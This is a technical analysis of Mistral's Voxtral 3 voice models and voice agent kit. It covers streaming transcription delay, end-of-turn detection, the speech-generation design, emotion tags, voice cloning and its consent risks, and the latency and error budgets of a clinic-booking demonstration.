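Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first increases in delay. Going from 240 to 480 milliseconds removes about two mistakes per hundred words on FLEURS, while going from 960 to 2,400 removes one. On the telephone conversations, waiting beyond 480 milliseconds helps very little, and at 960 the live model does as well as the model for recordings. On noisy audio, each longer delay continues to help, but the live model never matches the model for recordings.

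Liu and colleagues say the live model matches the quality of models that transcribe recordings, with a delay of less than a second. They put it on a par with OpenAI's Whisper at a delay of 480 milliseconds. That is roughly right, but Whisper, which had an error rate of 8.2% on the same FLEURS languages, was easy to match by then. At the same delay, the live model made almost 50% more errors than Mistral's own model for recordings.

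The researchers improved these scores by putting 2.56 seconds of artificial silence before the real audio, which cut the error rate on long English recordings from 11.0% to 7.7%. This doesn't make the caller wait longer, because the server processes the silence all at once before the first real sound arrives. The researchers suspect that the decoder directs attention to these empty first steps when nothing else is relevant, but they didn't test this. Anyone running the February model on their own servers should check that their software adds the silence.

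Mistral reported an average word error rate for Voxtral 3 of 7.4% at a delay of 240 milliseconds and 5.7% at 2,400, according to Fernandez. The test was FLEURS-35, presumably the FLEURS sentences in 35 languages. The February averages cover only 13 languages, so comparing the two delays within each generation is more informative than comparing averages across generations. The February model made about 60% more errors at 240 milliseconds than at 2,400, while the October model made only about 30% more. The different languages may explain part of this, but it suggests that the new model handles short delays better, which is the improvement a phone agent needs most.

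Mistral claims a delay of under 500 milliseconds for the live model, according to Cornelißen. This would fit a setting of 480 milliseconds, the default for the February model in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used library of AI models. The word error rate at that setting is probably between Mistral's two published figures. The delay and error figures all come from Mistral, which sells the model. The good results from Artificial Analysis were for the two models that transcribe recordings, and Fernandez noted just after the launch that no independent test had yet covered the 45 languages and dialects of live transcription.

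### Silence is a poor sign that someone has finished

Even a perfect live transcript doesn't show a voice agent when to reply. The February model outputs padding both when a caller has finished and when the caller has only paused, for example to look for a pair of glasses. According to Vision Agents, a framework for building voice and video agents, its Voxtral transcription component has no built-in turn detection, so developers should add a separate plugin such as Smart Turn or Vogent. That advice evidently concerns the older model, because Mistral lists turn detection as a feature of the new one.

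The simplest detector is a timer that starts when the caller goes quiet and ends the turn if it runs out before more speech arrives. *End-of-Utterance Timeout*, a documentation page from Smallest.ai, describes one for the speech company's Pulse transcription model. Developers can set the timer from 100 to 10,000 milliseconds, and the default is 800.

For example, the agent asks for a French mobile number, which has ten digits that people usually say in pairs. The caller says "06 12 34", stops for 1.1 seconds to find the right line on a card, and continues with "56 78".

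An 800-millisecond timer runs out during the pause. The language model receives six digits and starts a reply, perhaps to say that the number is too short. The caller resumes 0.3 seconds later and may be talking over the agent. The last four digits arrive as a new turn, so even if the conversation recovers, the software has to join the two fragments. If it passes only the first six digits to a tool, the agent searches for a customer who doesn't exist.

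The developer could raise the timer to 1,500 milliseconds. The agent would then get all ten digits, but it would also wait 1.5 seconds after every turn in the call, even a simple "yes". Over a call with twenty turns, the change would add 14 seconds of silence. Callers who hear nothing also tend to ask "Hello?", which starts another turn.

A timer of length T interrupts the speaker at every pause longer than T and delays every reply by T, so changing T to reduce one fault makes the other worse. Mistral's documentation describes turn-taking as the same choice between cutting people off and answering late.

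### Predicting the end of a turn

People are better at telling when a speaker has finished because they don't rely on silence. They notice that "06 12 34" is too short for a phone number, and that a voice usually sounds different at the end of a sentence than in the middle of a list.

To use such cues, Mistral gave the Voxtral 3 live model a separate prediction head, which is a small output layer on top of the larger network. The main head picks the next token of the transcript, while the separate head performs what Mistral calls semantic voice activity detection. Ordinary voice activity detection only distinguishes speech from silence. The semantic version combines acoustic cues with the meaning of the sentence, according to Le Recul, and Mistral uses its predictions to decide whether the turn has ended.

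End-of-turn detection is a feature of the live model. Mistral's announcement confusingly mentions it in the description of Voxtral Small Transcribe 3, which only transcribes recordings, where nobody is waiting for an answer.

A predictor of this kind usually works with two time limits. The agent never replies before a minimum silence has passed, and it always replies after a timeout, whatever the prediction. The phone number example below uses illustrative values of 300 milliseconds for the minimum silence and 2,500 for the timeout.

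| Detector | At the 1.1-second pause | After the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Timer of 800 ms | Cuts in after 0.8 seconds | Ends the turn after 0.8 seconds |
| Timer of 1,500 ms | Waits | Ends the turn after 1.5 seconds |
| Prediction, correct both times | Waits | Ends the turn after 0.3 seconds |
| Prediction, wrong both times | Cuts in after 0.3 seconds | Ends the turn after 2.5 seconds |

A correct prediction gives the caller more time to pause in the middle of the number and a faster reply at the end, a combination no timer can offer, but a wrong one produces a worse result than either timer. The timeout helps only when the agent would otherwise wait too long. If the caller has lost the card and stays silent, the agent speaks after 2.5 seconds and can offer to wait. Only the minimum silence protects the caller from a premature reply, and raising it slows every turn again.

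The streaming delay also limits how fast the agent can respond. At a setting of 480 milliseconds, the last digit of a number the caller reads out appears in the transcript at least 480 milliseconds after the caller says it. If the turn ends after 300 milliseconds of silence, the language model won't receive the end of the number. A server with spare capacity could shorten the delay by running the remaining steps on artificial silence faster than real time. Otherwise, a developer gains nothing by setting the minimum silence far below the streaming delay.

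Phone numbers are a fairly easy test because their length is known, but reference numbers are harder. In Mistral's staged call, Béatrice says "4402... sorry, 4420 1187." A four-digit reference would be plausible, and the words alone don't show that a correction is coming. If the detector ends her turn at the pause, the agent looks up the wrong letter before she can correct herself. Her intonation might help. So might an instruction that references have eight digits, if it reaches the part of the system that decides when to reply.

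### When to take the risk

How sure should a detector be before the agent speaks? If p is the probability that the caller has finished, replying now has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_cut, where C_cut is the harm done by an interruption. Waiting has an expected cost of p × C_wait, where C_wait is the harm done by a needless pause. Replying is the better choice when

p > C_cut / (C_cut + C_wait)

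If an interruption is nine times as bad as a needless pause, the agent should reply only when p exceeds 90%. If they are equally bad, 50% is enough. The right threshold depends on the question the agent has just asked. An early reply does little harm after "Shall I book it?", since most answers are one word long, but after "What's your account number?" it can cut the number short and disrupt the rest of the call.

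AssemblyAI's *Turn detection*, a guide to its competing live model, describes much the same approach as Mistral's. When a speaker pauses, the model uses the words so far to predict whether the speaker has finished or is only thinking. The guide gives a phone number as an example of something that can be split if the model cuts in too early. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but it shows that meaning-based detection isn't unique to Voxtral. Compared with the plugin approach, built-in detection gives the developer one fewer component to connect and keep in sync with the transcript, but a developer who dislikes the detector's results may find it harder to replace.

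In *Voice agent pacing needs more than silence timers*, a short commentary on Mistral's feature, O'Shei (2026) argues that prediction is necessary for agents to feel responsive but "swaps one headache for another". A timer is at least predictable, while a model that guesses wrong can interrupt just before a crucial detail. This is a good point, and it matters for testing. A developer can tell from a timer's setting which pauses it will interrupt, but a predictor's mistakes depend on what callers say and how they say it. It may well make more mistakes with people who speak hesitantly or in a second language, and an average over all callers would hide that.

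Averages can also make a detector seem better than it is in use. A detector that waits at 95% of the pauses in the middle of a turn will interrupt twice, on average, in a call with forty such pauses. If its mistakes are independent, only about 13% of such calls will have no interruptions (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). At 99%, the share rises to about 67%. The interruption rate isn't enough by itself, because a detector that always waits for the timeout would rarely interrupt. A useful comparison of Mistral's and AssemblyAI's detectors would run both on the same calls, set them to the same interruption rate, and measure how long each takes to recognise that a caller has finished.

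## Generating speech: Voxtral TTS 3, emotion tags and voice cloning

After a caller finishes speaking and the language model writes a reply, Voxtral TTS 3 reads it aloud. A sentence like "Your appointment is on Tuesday" can sound cheerful, bored or urgent, depending on how it is spoken. The March model, Voxtral TTS, based its delivery mostly on a sample recording, while Voxtral TTS 3 lets developers control the delivery directly.

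Mistral does not appear to have disclosed how Voxtral TTS 3 works internally. Its December technical post covers only the transcription models, so the best guide is Mistral's paper on the March model, though the new model may differ. Both models produce sound at 24,000 samples a second, and the new one still accepts the older voices, according to the plugin notes of LiveKit (2026), a company that makes software for live audio and video. These similarities are weak evidence of a shared design, since quite different systems could have both.

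### Writing sound as tokens

A language model predicts tokens, so Mistral first needed a way to represent sound as tokens. The March model uses a neural network called a codec. Its encoder compresses every 80 milliseconds of sound into a frame of 37 tokens, and its decoder reconstructs the sound from those frames.

One token in each frame is "semantic" and mainly represents what the person is saying. It has 8,192 possible values. The other 36 are "acoustic" and represent the remaining detail, such as the character of the voice. Each of these has 21 possible values. At 12.5 frames a second, the codec needs

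12.5 × (log₂ 8192 + 36 × log₂ 21) ≈ 2,140 bits per second

Uncompressed 16-bit audio at the same sampling rate takes about 180 times as many bits. The semantic token uses only 13 of the roughly 171 bits in a frame, so more than nine-tenths of the bits the model generates describe how the speech sounds.

To tie the semantic tokens to words, Mistral ran the training audio through OpenAI's Whisper and trained the codec to make its semantic tokens resemble Whisper's internal state at the matching point in the transcript. Mistral says codecs trained to match models that never saw transcripts tend to capture the sounds of speech better than its meaning.

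### From text to a voice

The March model receives a sample of the desired voice, already converted to frames, followed by the text to speak. Its decoder then predicts semantic tokens one at a time until it produces an end-of-audio marker. Mistral built the decoder from Ministral 3B, the same language model as in Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3.

A ten-second reply needs 125 semantic tokens and 4,500 acoustic ones. Predicting the acoustic tokens one by one would be slow, so Mistral generates all 36 in a frame together with a method called flow matching. It starts from 36 random numbers and moves them in eight steps towards values that make a plausible sound. At each step, a small network looks at the current numbers x_t, the progress so far t and the decoder's internal state h, and predicts a velocity v, which gives the direction and speed of each number's movement:

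x_(t+1/8) = x_t + v/8

Suppose one number starts at 0.9 and should end at −0.3. The ideal velocity is −1.2, so each of the eight steps lowers the number by 0.15. In training, the right values come from real recordings, and the network learns the straight path from noise to each of them. When generating speech, the network doesn't have the right values, so it has to estimate the velocity again at every step. The model then rounds the results to the nearest of the 21 levels and feeds the finished frame back to the decoder. Because the process starts from random numbers, the same sentence can sound slightly different each time.

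Mistral also tried a method that predicts the acoustic tokens in 36 successive steps. It worked reasonably well, but human listeners preferred flow matching, particularly for expressiveness.

A further setting, α, determines how strongly the decoder's state steers the sound. The network calculates the velocity once with that state and once without it, and combines the two:

v = α × v_with + (1 − α) × v_without

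Mistral chose α = 1.2, which increases the difference between the two velocities by 20%. Higher values improved almost all the automated scores, but Mistral's listeners found that they made the speech follow the voice sample too closely and lose emotions implied by the text. For example, when the sample is calm and the sentence is excited, α affects whether the speech sounds calm or excited.

Mistral finished the training with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs and which Mistral also used for transcription. The model read the same text several times, and Mistral picked the better and worse readings with automated measures that included likeness to the voice sample, steady loudness and word error rate. For generated speech, word error rate measures how much a transcript of the audio differs from the original text. Afterwards the model skipped fewer words. Its word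 error rate fell from 4.1% to 0.8% in German but rose from 3.4% to 5.0% in Hindi. Mistral limited this phase to one pass through the data because longer training on synthetic speech made the voice more robotic.

### Emotion tags and other controls

Mistral's *Text to Speech*, a documentation page for the March model, presents the lack of emotion tags as an advantage because the model follows the intonation and rhythm of the sample. This is convenient if the sample already has the right mood, but otherwise the developer needs another recording of the same person. Mistral used such recordings for its own tests of angry or happy speech.

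According to Mistral's documentation, Voxtral TTS 3 has 34 emotion tags and two pace tags, which let a developer change the delivery without changing the voice. LiveKit also documents an expressiveness setting from 1 to 5 and phoneme hints, which specify a word's pronunciation in the International Phonetic Alphabet.

Here is how a furniture shop's agent might use emotion tags to report a late delivery. The tag names and square brackets are placeholders that a developer would replace with Mistral's own.

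```
[apologetic] I'm sorry, Ms Nguyen, your table won't arrive today.
[cheerful] The driver can bring it tomorrow at ten.
[slow] Your delivery code is four, zero, seven, one.
```

expressiveness: 2
phoneme hint: Nguyen = w, ɪ, n
```

The first tag suits the bad news but would sound odd on the second sentence. The third slows the voice while the customer looks for a pen. A low expressiveness setting seems sensible for a shop because a theatrical apology for a late table could sound like mockery. The hint makes the voice say "win", a common English pronunciation of Nguyen, but the shop should use the pronunciation Ms Nguyen uses.

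Phoneme hints do for speaking what context biasing does for transcription, and a clinic with a Dr Szczepański may need both.

The delivery code is written in words because Mistral's *Speech Generation*, a guide to the March model, recommends writing numbers as people would say them. "1234", for example, could be a quantity or a code. The guide also recommends "F-B-I" over "FBI", warns against emojis and markdown, and suggests keeping each text under 300 words. This advice is probably still sound for the new model. Language models often answer with bullet points and bold type, so the developer has to tell them that the text will be read aloud.

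"Emotional" speech here means speech whose delivery the user can control. The apologetic tag works like a stage direction to sound sorry, and the result isn't evidence that the model feels sorry.

An emotion tag doesn't show that the agent has detected the customer's mood, because Voxtral TTS 3 works from text, a voice and some settings, and doesn't receive the caller's audio. Mistral says the new voices adjust their emotion, pace and emphasis to the "conversational context", but in a pipeline agent that context is only text, so the language model might choose a cheerful tag when replying to a furious customer. A cautious developer could limit the agent to three or four tags and leave out those that would do the most harm if used at the wrong moment.

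### Speaking before the reply is complete

To shorten the caller's wait, LiveKit's plugin by default sends the language model's first sentence to Mistral as soon as it is complete, using an ordinary web request, and starts playing the speech while the language model writes the rest. A longer first sentence means a longer wait. If the language model writes 20 words a second, "Let me check that for you" is ready after 0.3 seconds, but a 40-word sentence takes two seconds.

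The alternative is a connection that stays open between requests. The plugin passes text to Voxtral TTS 3 as the language model produces it, and audio streams back continuously. This avoids waiting for the end of a sentence, but the voice may have to start speaking before it is clear whether the sentence is a question.

The live connection has some documented limits. It always returns raw, uncompressed audio, even if the developer requests another format. It also can't handle a single request of more than about 3,500 characters, or roughly four minutes of English speech, so the plugin splits longer replies.

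A bigger problem is that phoneme hints work only with ordinary web requests, so the furniture shop would have to choose between the faster connection and a reliable way of saying Ms Nguyen's name. It could respell her name as "Win" in the text sent to the voice, but respelling is much less precise for a name like Szczepański.

Mistral's published delays for the March model vary widely depending on where they were measured. In the paper, Mistral reported 70 milliseconds for one request on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, with 500 characters of text and a ten-second voice sample. With 32 requests at once, the delay rose to 552 milliseconds. On Mistral's online service, the first raw audio took about 0.8 seconds to reach the customer and the first MP3 audio about three seconds, according to the documentation. The model accounted for about 90 milliseconds of that. Voxtral TTS 3 may well be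 faster, but a developer should measure the delay before the first audible sound from the place where the agent will run.

### A short clip or thirty minutes

Mistral offers two ways to copy a particular person's voice. Ordinary cloning uses a short clip, which Mistral specified as three to 30 seconds for the March model. The clip goes before the text as a series of frames, about 38 for three seconds, and the model continues in the same voice. The voice is available immediately because none of the model's parameters change. LiveKit's plugin, which now uses Voxtral TTS 3 by default, still accepts a clip for cloning.

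A three-second clip holds about eight words, usually in one mood, so the model has to infer how the same person would sound when apologising or reading out a code. The March model also copied accents. According to Mistral's guide, a French clip with an English text produced English with a French accent. That might suit a Paris hotel, but not a company that wants to sound local everywhere.

Pro Voice, which Mistral introduced with Voxtral 3, uses 30 minutes of recordings. Mistral says it reproduces a speaker's distinctive character, emotional range and speaking style across languages, and Le Recul reports that it covers all supported languages. Half an hour of speech is around 4,500 words, enough to include the person explaining, apologising and joking.

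Mistral calls Pro Voice an "adaptation", which suggests that it adjusts the model to the speaker. Half an hour of sound would fill 22,500 frames in the March codec, which would be impractical to process before every reply. Mistral's programming reference, *Audio Voices*, labels each copied voice "ivc" or "pvc", which probably stand for instant voice cloning (the short-clip method) and professional voice cloning (Pro Voice).

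A business that just wants a pleasant voice can use a preset one. Preset voices require no recording and raise no question about whose voice the caller is hearing. The download page for Mistral's March model, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, already listed 20 of them.

### What listeners preferred

In Mistral's best-known speech generation result, listeners preferred the March model to ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in 68.4% of comparisons of cloned voices. The company took high-quality recordings of two well-known speakers in each of nine languages and had both models imitate them on 60 texts. Native speakers compared the results without knowing which model had produced each one. They judged naturalness and expressiveness as well as likeness to the original, so the version they preferred was not necessarily the closer copy.

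The March model's win rate varied widely by language. It won 87.8% of the time in Spanish and 79.8% in Hindi, but only 60.8% in English and 54.4% in French. In Dutch it was effectively tied, at 49.4%.

Mistral also compared its preset voices with its competitors', using four voices in English and French. In some tests the models had to infer the emotion from the text, and in others the testers specified it.

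| Opponent | Emotion | March model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | Inferred from the text | 58.3% |
| ElevenLabs v3 | Inferred from the text | 55.4% |
| ElevenLabs v3 | Specified | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS (Google) | Inferred from the text | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS (Google) | Specified | 35.4% |

Google's model clearly beat Mistral's, and Mistral deserves credit for publishing that result. ElevenLabs v3 did better with human listeners than ElevenLabs Flash, but the cloning test included only Flash. The 68.4% win rate therefore shows an advantage over one competing model and doesn't establish that Mistral's cloned voices are the best.

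These preset-voice figures also leave out ties, which may make listeners' preferences look stronger than they were. A win rate of 58.3% could come from 35 wins, 25 losses and 40 ties in 100 comparisons. Of the 77 texts, 66 called for a particular emotion and 11 were neutral, whereas a service desk mostly reads out times, prices and addresses. The listeners also heard full 24-kilohertz audio, and a traditional phone line would remove much of the detail they were judging.

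VentureBeat reported slightly higher figures from Mistral at the March launch, about 63% for preset voices and nearly 70% for custom ones. The paper's figures are better to use because the paper describes the test.

All these results concern a model that Mistral has since replaced. For an outside view, Artificial Analysis runs listening arenas, in which visitors vote on pairs of samples. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* explains that it converts the votes into Elo scores, a rating system known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that listeners prefer model A, with score R_A, to model B, with score R_B, is

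P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The March model scored 1,077 in June, according to Artificial Analysis' *Voxtral TTS Quality Elo, Speed & Price Analysis*. In August, Simba 3.2 led the arena for companies' own voices with 1,229, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*. If the two scores are comparable, listeners would choose the March model over Simba about 29% of the time. The comparison is rough because scores shift as new models and votes arrive, and Artificial Analysis runs more than one arena.

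Voxtral TTS 3 reportedly ranked 12th in each of two arenas at its launch in October. That rank may make the gap to the leader sound larger than it is. In the August list, the seventh-place model was only 33 points behind the first, so listeners would prefer the leader to it about 55% of the time, a difference most callers would struggle to notice.

Votes are also a poor measure of whether a voice reads names and numbers correctly, which Mistral's own launch chart for the new model addresses. The March model misread slightly more words than ElevenLabs Flash in English (0.6% against 0.3%) and French (3.2% against 2.3%), but listeners still preferred it in both languages. Accuracy matters more than listener preference when a pharmacy reads out doses.

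### Consent and impersonation

The policy in Mistral's *Voices*, part of the March model's documentation, forbids customers to impersonate others or to clone a voice without explicit consent. It also makes customers responsible for telling people that speech is AI-generated where the law requires it.

The API requires much less. To create a voice, a customer sends a name and an audio sample, and can add details such as language and age. Mistral's reference lists no field for a signed form or a recorded statement from the speaker. Mistral may check some customers in other ways, particularly for Pro Voice, but the request itself doesn't show whether a customer is cloning their own voice or a stranger's, copied from a voicemail greeting.

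Other companies could make misuse easier to trace with a watermark, an inaudible signal that software can detect. Neither the policy nor the programming reference mentions one for Mistral's voices. Customers who need one should ask Mistral to confirm in writing whether its audio is watermarked, and test any watermark over a phone line, where compression may damage it.

The clones are dangerous because they are good. Mistral used SEED-TTS, a public test set, to measure how closely generated speech matched the original speaker, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The March model scored 0.63, compared with 0.41 for ElevenLabs Flash and 0.39 for ElevenLabs v3. The quality that helps the model win listening tests also helps a fraudster impersonate someone in a call to their parents, and three seconds of a person's speech is easy to find if they have posted a video.

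Mistral's service rejects certain texts, according to the guide to the March model. This kind of filter can catch threats or abuse, but "Hi Mum, I've lost my phone, can you call me on this number?" is an ordinary sentence. It becomes fraud when a scammer uses a clone of her child's voice to say it, so checking that the speaker consented to the cloning would do more than checking the text.

When cloning runs on Mistral's own servers, the company can also intervene by closing an account or deleting a voice. Slator reported that the March model's public download worked only with fixed voices and that cloning required Mistral's platform. Voxtral TTS 3 has no public download. However, Mistral may be unable to see how a customer uses the model when running it privately, and that customer would have to do the checking itself.

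## The voice agent SDK: from a caller's words to a completed task

Mistral's Voice Agents SDK passes audio and text between the live transcriber, the language model and Voxtral TTS 3, and connects the language model to a company's systems. Mistral's staged call with Béatrice shows how this works and how an agent can go wrong even when every word is transcribed correctly.

### What happens when Béatrice reads out her number

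Béatrice opens by asking for help with a French referral letter. The agent needs no outside information to respond, so it just asks for the reference number. Her answer sets off a longer sequence:

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Phone or browser | Live transcriber | The sound of Béatrice reading out the number |
| Live transcriber | Language model | The text "4402... sorry, 4420 1187" |
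| Language model | Clinic's software | `get_referral(ref="4420 1187")` |
| Clinic's software | Language model | The text of the letter, in French |
| Language model | Voxtral TTS 3 | A reply in English that quotes one French sentence |
| Voxtral TTS 3 | Phone or browser | The sound of the reply |

The transcriber sends the language model both numbers and the word "sorry". The language model has to infer that "sorry" cancels "4402", and it puts only the corrected number in the tool call. The clinic's code then determines whether to carry out the request.

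The letter in Mistral's demonstration is a request for "un avis dermatologique", a dermatologist's opinion. It mentions a hydrocortisone cream and ends with "Dr Martin, Clinique du Parc". Once Béatrice accepts the Tuesday slot, the language model sends `book_appointment(slot="Nov 3 17:45")` and the clinic's software returns "confirmed".

The call doesn't show two steps that a clinic's agent would need. The letter contains no appointment times, yet the agent offers one without a visible calendar lookup. Without that lookup, the language model could invent a slot. The agent also promises to text Béatrice the details, but no tool call sends a text. Mistral may have cut both steps to keep the demonstration short.

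Two other mistakes are more troubling, and better transcription wouldn't prevent either. The agent tells Béatrice that Dr Martin is the dermatologist, but letters usually end with the sender's name, so Dr Martin may well be the doctor who wrote this one. The agent also says "Tuesday" without a date. The booking is for Tuesday 3 November, but if Béatrice had called on launch day, 20 October, she could easily have expected 27 October.

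In Fernandez's more careful version of an appointment call, the system tells callers at the start that they are speaking to a machine. The company's own software checks which slots are free and explicitly confirms the details before recording anything.

### What Mistral supplies and what LiveKit supplies

Mistral built its kit on LiveKit's software for live audio and video, as Le Recul points out. Mistral's code example shows this dependence, since it includes a warning about a harmless LiveKit message that can appear when a session opens or closes.

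LiveKit mainly carries sound between the caller and the agent. It runs a media server based on WebRTC, a standard for live audio and video in browsers and apps, and offers code for websites, iPhones and Android phones. If a packet of sound arrives too late to play, a WebRTC receiver normally skips it, because a tiny gap in a word disturbs a conversation less than a growing delay.

Telephone calls arrive through SIP, a protocol that sets up and ends calls over the internet. The company needs a phone number and a SIP trunk, a connection from its phone provider. LiveKit then places the call in a "room", the same kind of shared session that a browser user joins. According to LiveKit, an agent's code needs no significant changes to handle phone calls.

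LiveKit's telephone software also supports keypad tones and call transfers. A clinic could let callers key in a number the agent keeps getting wrong, and transfer those who need a receptionist. Mistral's documentation index describes its telephone feature only as a way to answer calls, so developers would need to check whether Mistral's kit also offers keypad input, transfers and outgoing calls.

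Mistral's kit handles the conversation itself and produces a running transcript of each session, labelling each piece of text as the caller's or the agent's. Developers can save numbered versions of an agent's settings, so they can check which instructions it had during a bad call. The kit can also notify the company's server when a call starts, ends or fails. Mistral signs these messages so that the server can check where they came from. A clinic could use a failure message to prompt staff to ring the patient back.

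Any visitor to a web page could find a permanent API key stored in its code. Mistral's guide for browser agents therefore uses a "server-assisted" session, in which the website owner's server helps open the connection.

Phone audio needs converting because, according to Fernandez, Mistral's kit requires 48,000 samples a second, while telephones often send only 8,000. A gateway can turn each sample into six, but it can't restore the high frequencies that the phone line removed. Fernandez therefore warns that a successful browser demonstration doesn't prove the agent will work as well by phone.

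Developers can also skip Mistral's kit and use Mistral's models as plugins in LiveKit's own agent framework, which takes more work but gives them more control. LiveKit's plugin guides help with both routes because the speech models are the same, though setting names and defaults may differ in Mistral's kit.

### Tools, and who runs them

Mistral lists four kinds of tool for voice agents: web search, document libraries, connectors and the developer's own functions. A document library lets the agent search files the company has uploaded. A connector links the agent to an outside service, such as Google Calendar or Notion. According to LiveKit, web search, document libraries and connectors run on Mistral's side. The developer's functions, which would probably include `get_referral` and `book_appointment`, run in the company's application.

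To add a function, a developer typically gives the language model the function's name, a description and a list of inputs. The model chooses a function by comparing these descriptions with the conversation, so a vague description can lead it to choose the wrong function even when the code works.

The company's code carries out the request, so it can enforce rules that the language model might break. For example, `book_appointment` could accept only slots that a calendar lookup returned earlier in the same call. If the model invented a slot, the code would return an error instead of booking it.

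Fernandez recommends limiting each tool to a narrow action, so that permission to read a calendar doesn't include permission to edit a customer's record. He would also bring in a person for sensitive requests and repeated misunderstandings. He thinks letting the first version of an agent confirm a payment or cancellation on its own is a disproportionate risk. That seems right for payments. Cancelling an appointment is less serious if the clinic can restore it, but somebody else may take the slot within minutes.

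Some tools are riskier when combined. An agent that reads medical letters and searches the web could put details from a letter into a search query. Mistral's documentation for its text agents includes an example that turns off web search once a bank's agent has read private data. A clinic's booking agent doesn't need web search, so the clinic can leave it out.

While a tool runs, the caller hears nothing unless the agent says something. Mistral's tools page covers "fillers", which are short phrases such as "Let me find that letter". Fillers should describe what the agent is trying to do, without claiming that it has worked. For example, "I'm booking that now" is fine, but "That's booked" may turn out to be false.

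### When the caller interrupts

Callers talk over agents to correct them, or because they have already heard enough. Mistral says its agent stops talking when they do, according to Le Recul. Speech generation usually runs ahead of playback, so the software also has to discard the audio waiting to play and stop the language model from writing more. It should then correct the record of the conversation to include only the part of the agent's reply that the caller heard.

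Suppose the agent says, "The next slot is Tuesday at 5:45 pm," but Béatrice interrupts after "Tuesday" to say, "Yes, that's fine." If the record contains the agent's full sentence, the language model will probably book 5:45, a time she never heard. The model can detect that it still needs to give her the time if the record stops at "Tuesday".

An interruption doesn't reverse a tool call, either. If Béatrice says "Wait, no" just after the language model sends `book_appointment`, the agent can stop speaking immediately, but the clinic's software may already have made the booking. The developer needs to provide a way to cancel the booking.

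The agent also shouldn't stop for every sound. People say "mm-hm" to show they are listening, and a speakerphone can send the agent's own voice back through the microphone. MaiAgent, a platform for building AI assistants, lets customers set how long someone must speak before it counts as an interruption. A longer minimum prevents needless stops, but the agent then talks for longer over people who want to interrupt.

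A second person in the room is harder to deal with because the live model can't label speakers while its built-in end-of-turn detection is on, according to LiveKit's *Mistral STT (speech-to-text) plugin guide*. If Béatrice's husband calls out "No, Wednesday!", the transcript won't show that someone else said it. A developer who needs speaker labels has to add a separate end-of-turn detector.

### Is "under a second" realistic?

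Le Recul reports Mistral's claim that each turn takes less than a second because no stage waits for the previous one to finish. TrustList repeats the figure. Neither account specifies the language model, the connection, whether the agent used a tool, or when timing started and stopped.

Mistral can't mean the time to finish speaking, since the agent's explanation of the letter would take about 14 seconds to read aloud. The most useful measure for a caller is the time from their last sound to the agent's first. Here is a rough budget for a turn without a tool call:

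| Stage | Quick turn | Slow turn |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the end of the turn and transcribe the last word | 400 ms | 560 ms |
| Write the first phrase of the reply | 200 ms | 400 ms |
| Generate the first sound | 90 ms | 550 ms |
| Send audio over the network and buffer it | 100 ms | 200 ms |
| Total | 790 ms | 1,710 ms |

The 400 milliseconds is the minimum silence in a LiveKit example. The 560 milliseconds is a streaming delay of 480 milliseconds plus one more 80-millisecond step to write a short word such as "yes". The speech generation figures are for the March model, on Mistral's service and on a single busy chip. The language model and network figures are assumptions.

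On this estimate, Mistral's claim is plausible for a simple turn on a lightly loaded system, with about 200 milliseconds to spare. A busy server or a slow connection could easily use that up. If Mistral measures from the moment the agent decides that the caller has finished, the same turn takes only 390 milliseconds.

The stages overlap only partly, because the language model can't safely answer a question before the caller has finished asking it. LiveKit's guide lists an `eager_end_threshold` setting, whose name suggests that the agent can start preparing a reply when the caller has probably finished, and discard it if they continue. In Béatrice's call, starting early at the pause after "4402" might waste one lookup. Calling `book_appointment` early could make a wrong booking, so developers should limit this method to actions that don't change anything.

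In its announcement, Mistral also calls for agents to "reason deeply", which is hard to do while replying quickly. Mistral Small 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, 200 tokens of reasoning would delay the reply by two seconds. LiveKit's sample settings for Mistral's language models turn this reasoning off and limit replies to 150 tokens.

Tool calls take longer because the language model has to work twice, first to write the request and then to turn the result into a reply. Suppose the model needs 300 milliseconds to write the request and the clinic's software needs 500 to answer it. With the other figures from the quick turn, the caller waits:

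400 + 300 + 500 + 200 + 90 + 100 = 1,590 milliseconds

Two of the agent's three replies in the demonstration depend on a tool call. Both would probably take more than a second, even under good conditions.

A filler could start after about 890 milliseconds, which meets the target if any sound counts as a reply. "Let me find that letter" lasts about two seconds and would hide a tool delay of up to 1.8 seconds. But when the tool takes only half a second, the real answer is ready after 1.59 seconds and can't play until the filler ends at 2.89 seconds, which makes the agent 1.3 seconds slower. It's better to start a filler only if the tool is taking a long time.

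### How one wrong word becomes a wrong booking

If the transcriber has a 4% chance of getting each digit wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that all eight digits of a reference number are right is:

0.96⁸ ≈ 72%

More than a quarter of callers would have at least one wrong digit in their number. With an error rate of 1%, that share falls to 8%.

The 4% figure is Voxtral Small Transcribe 3's average on sentences read aloud, so it may differ on live phone calls. Digits may be easier than average because there are only ten of them and they are all common words, but on a noisy line the model can't use context to guess a digit it missed.

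Errors also tend to cluster in particular calls. If 90 callers in 100 have clear lines and no errors, while the other ten have bad lines and 40% of their digits come out wrong, the average error rate is still 4%. But about 90 callers have their whole number recognized correctly, compared with 72 if the errors were independent. A company therefore needs to count failed calls as well as wrong words.

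The harm also depends on how the clinic numbers its letters. If it gives 50,000 letters random eight-digit references, a wrong number will match a real letter only about once in 2,000 attempts, so the agent will usually find nothing and ask again. If it numbers them in sequence, a mistake in the last digit will often bring up another patient's letter.

In Mistral's demonstration, the agent might not notice if the tool returned another patient's letter, because the letter doesn't include the patient's name. It refers to "ce patient", the masculine form, although the caller is called Béatrice. This may just be generic wording, but a receptionist might stop to check. The clinic could require a date of birth as well as the reference number, and have its code return the letter only if both match, so that the language model never receives a stranger's medical details.

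Mistakes with words other than digits can cause the same trouble. If the transcriber drops Béatrice's "sorry", the language model receives "4402 4420 1187". A length check would catch this, because the text has 12 digits instead of eight. But if the agent ends her turn too early, after "4402... sorry, 4420", the text has exactly eight digits and would pass the check. The agent could then look up a number she never gave.

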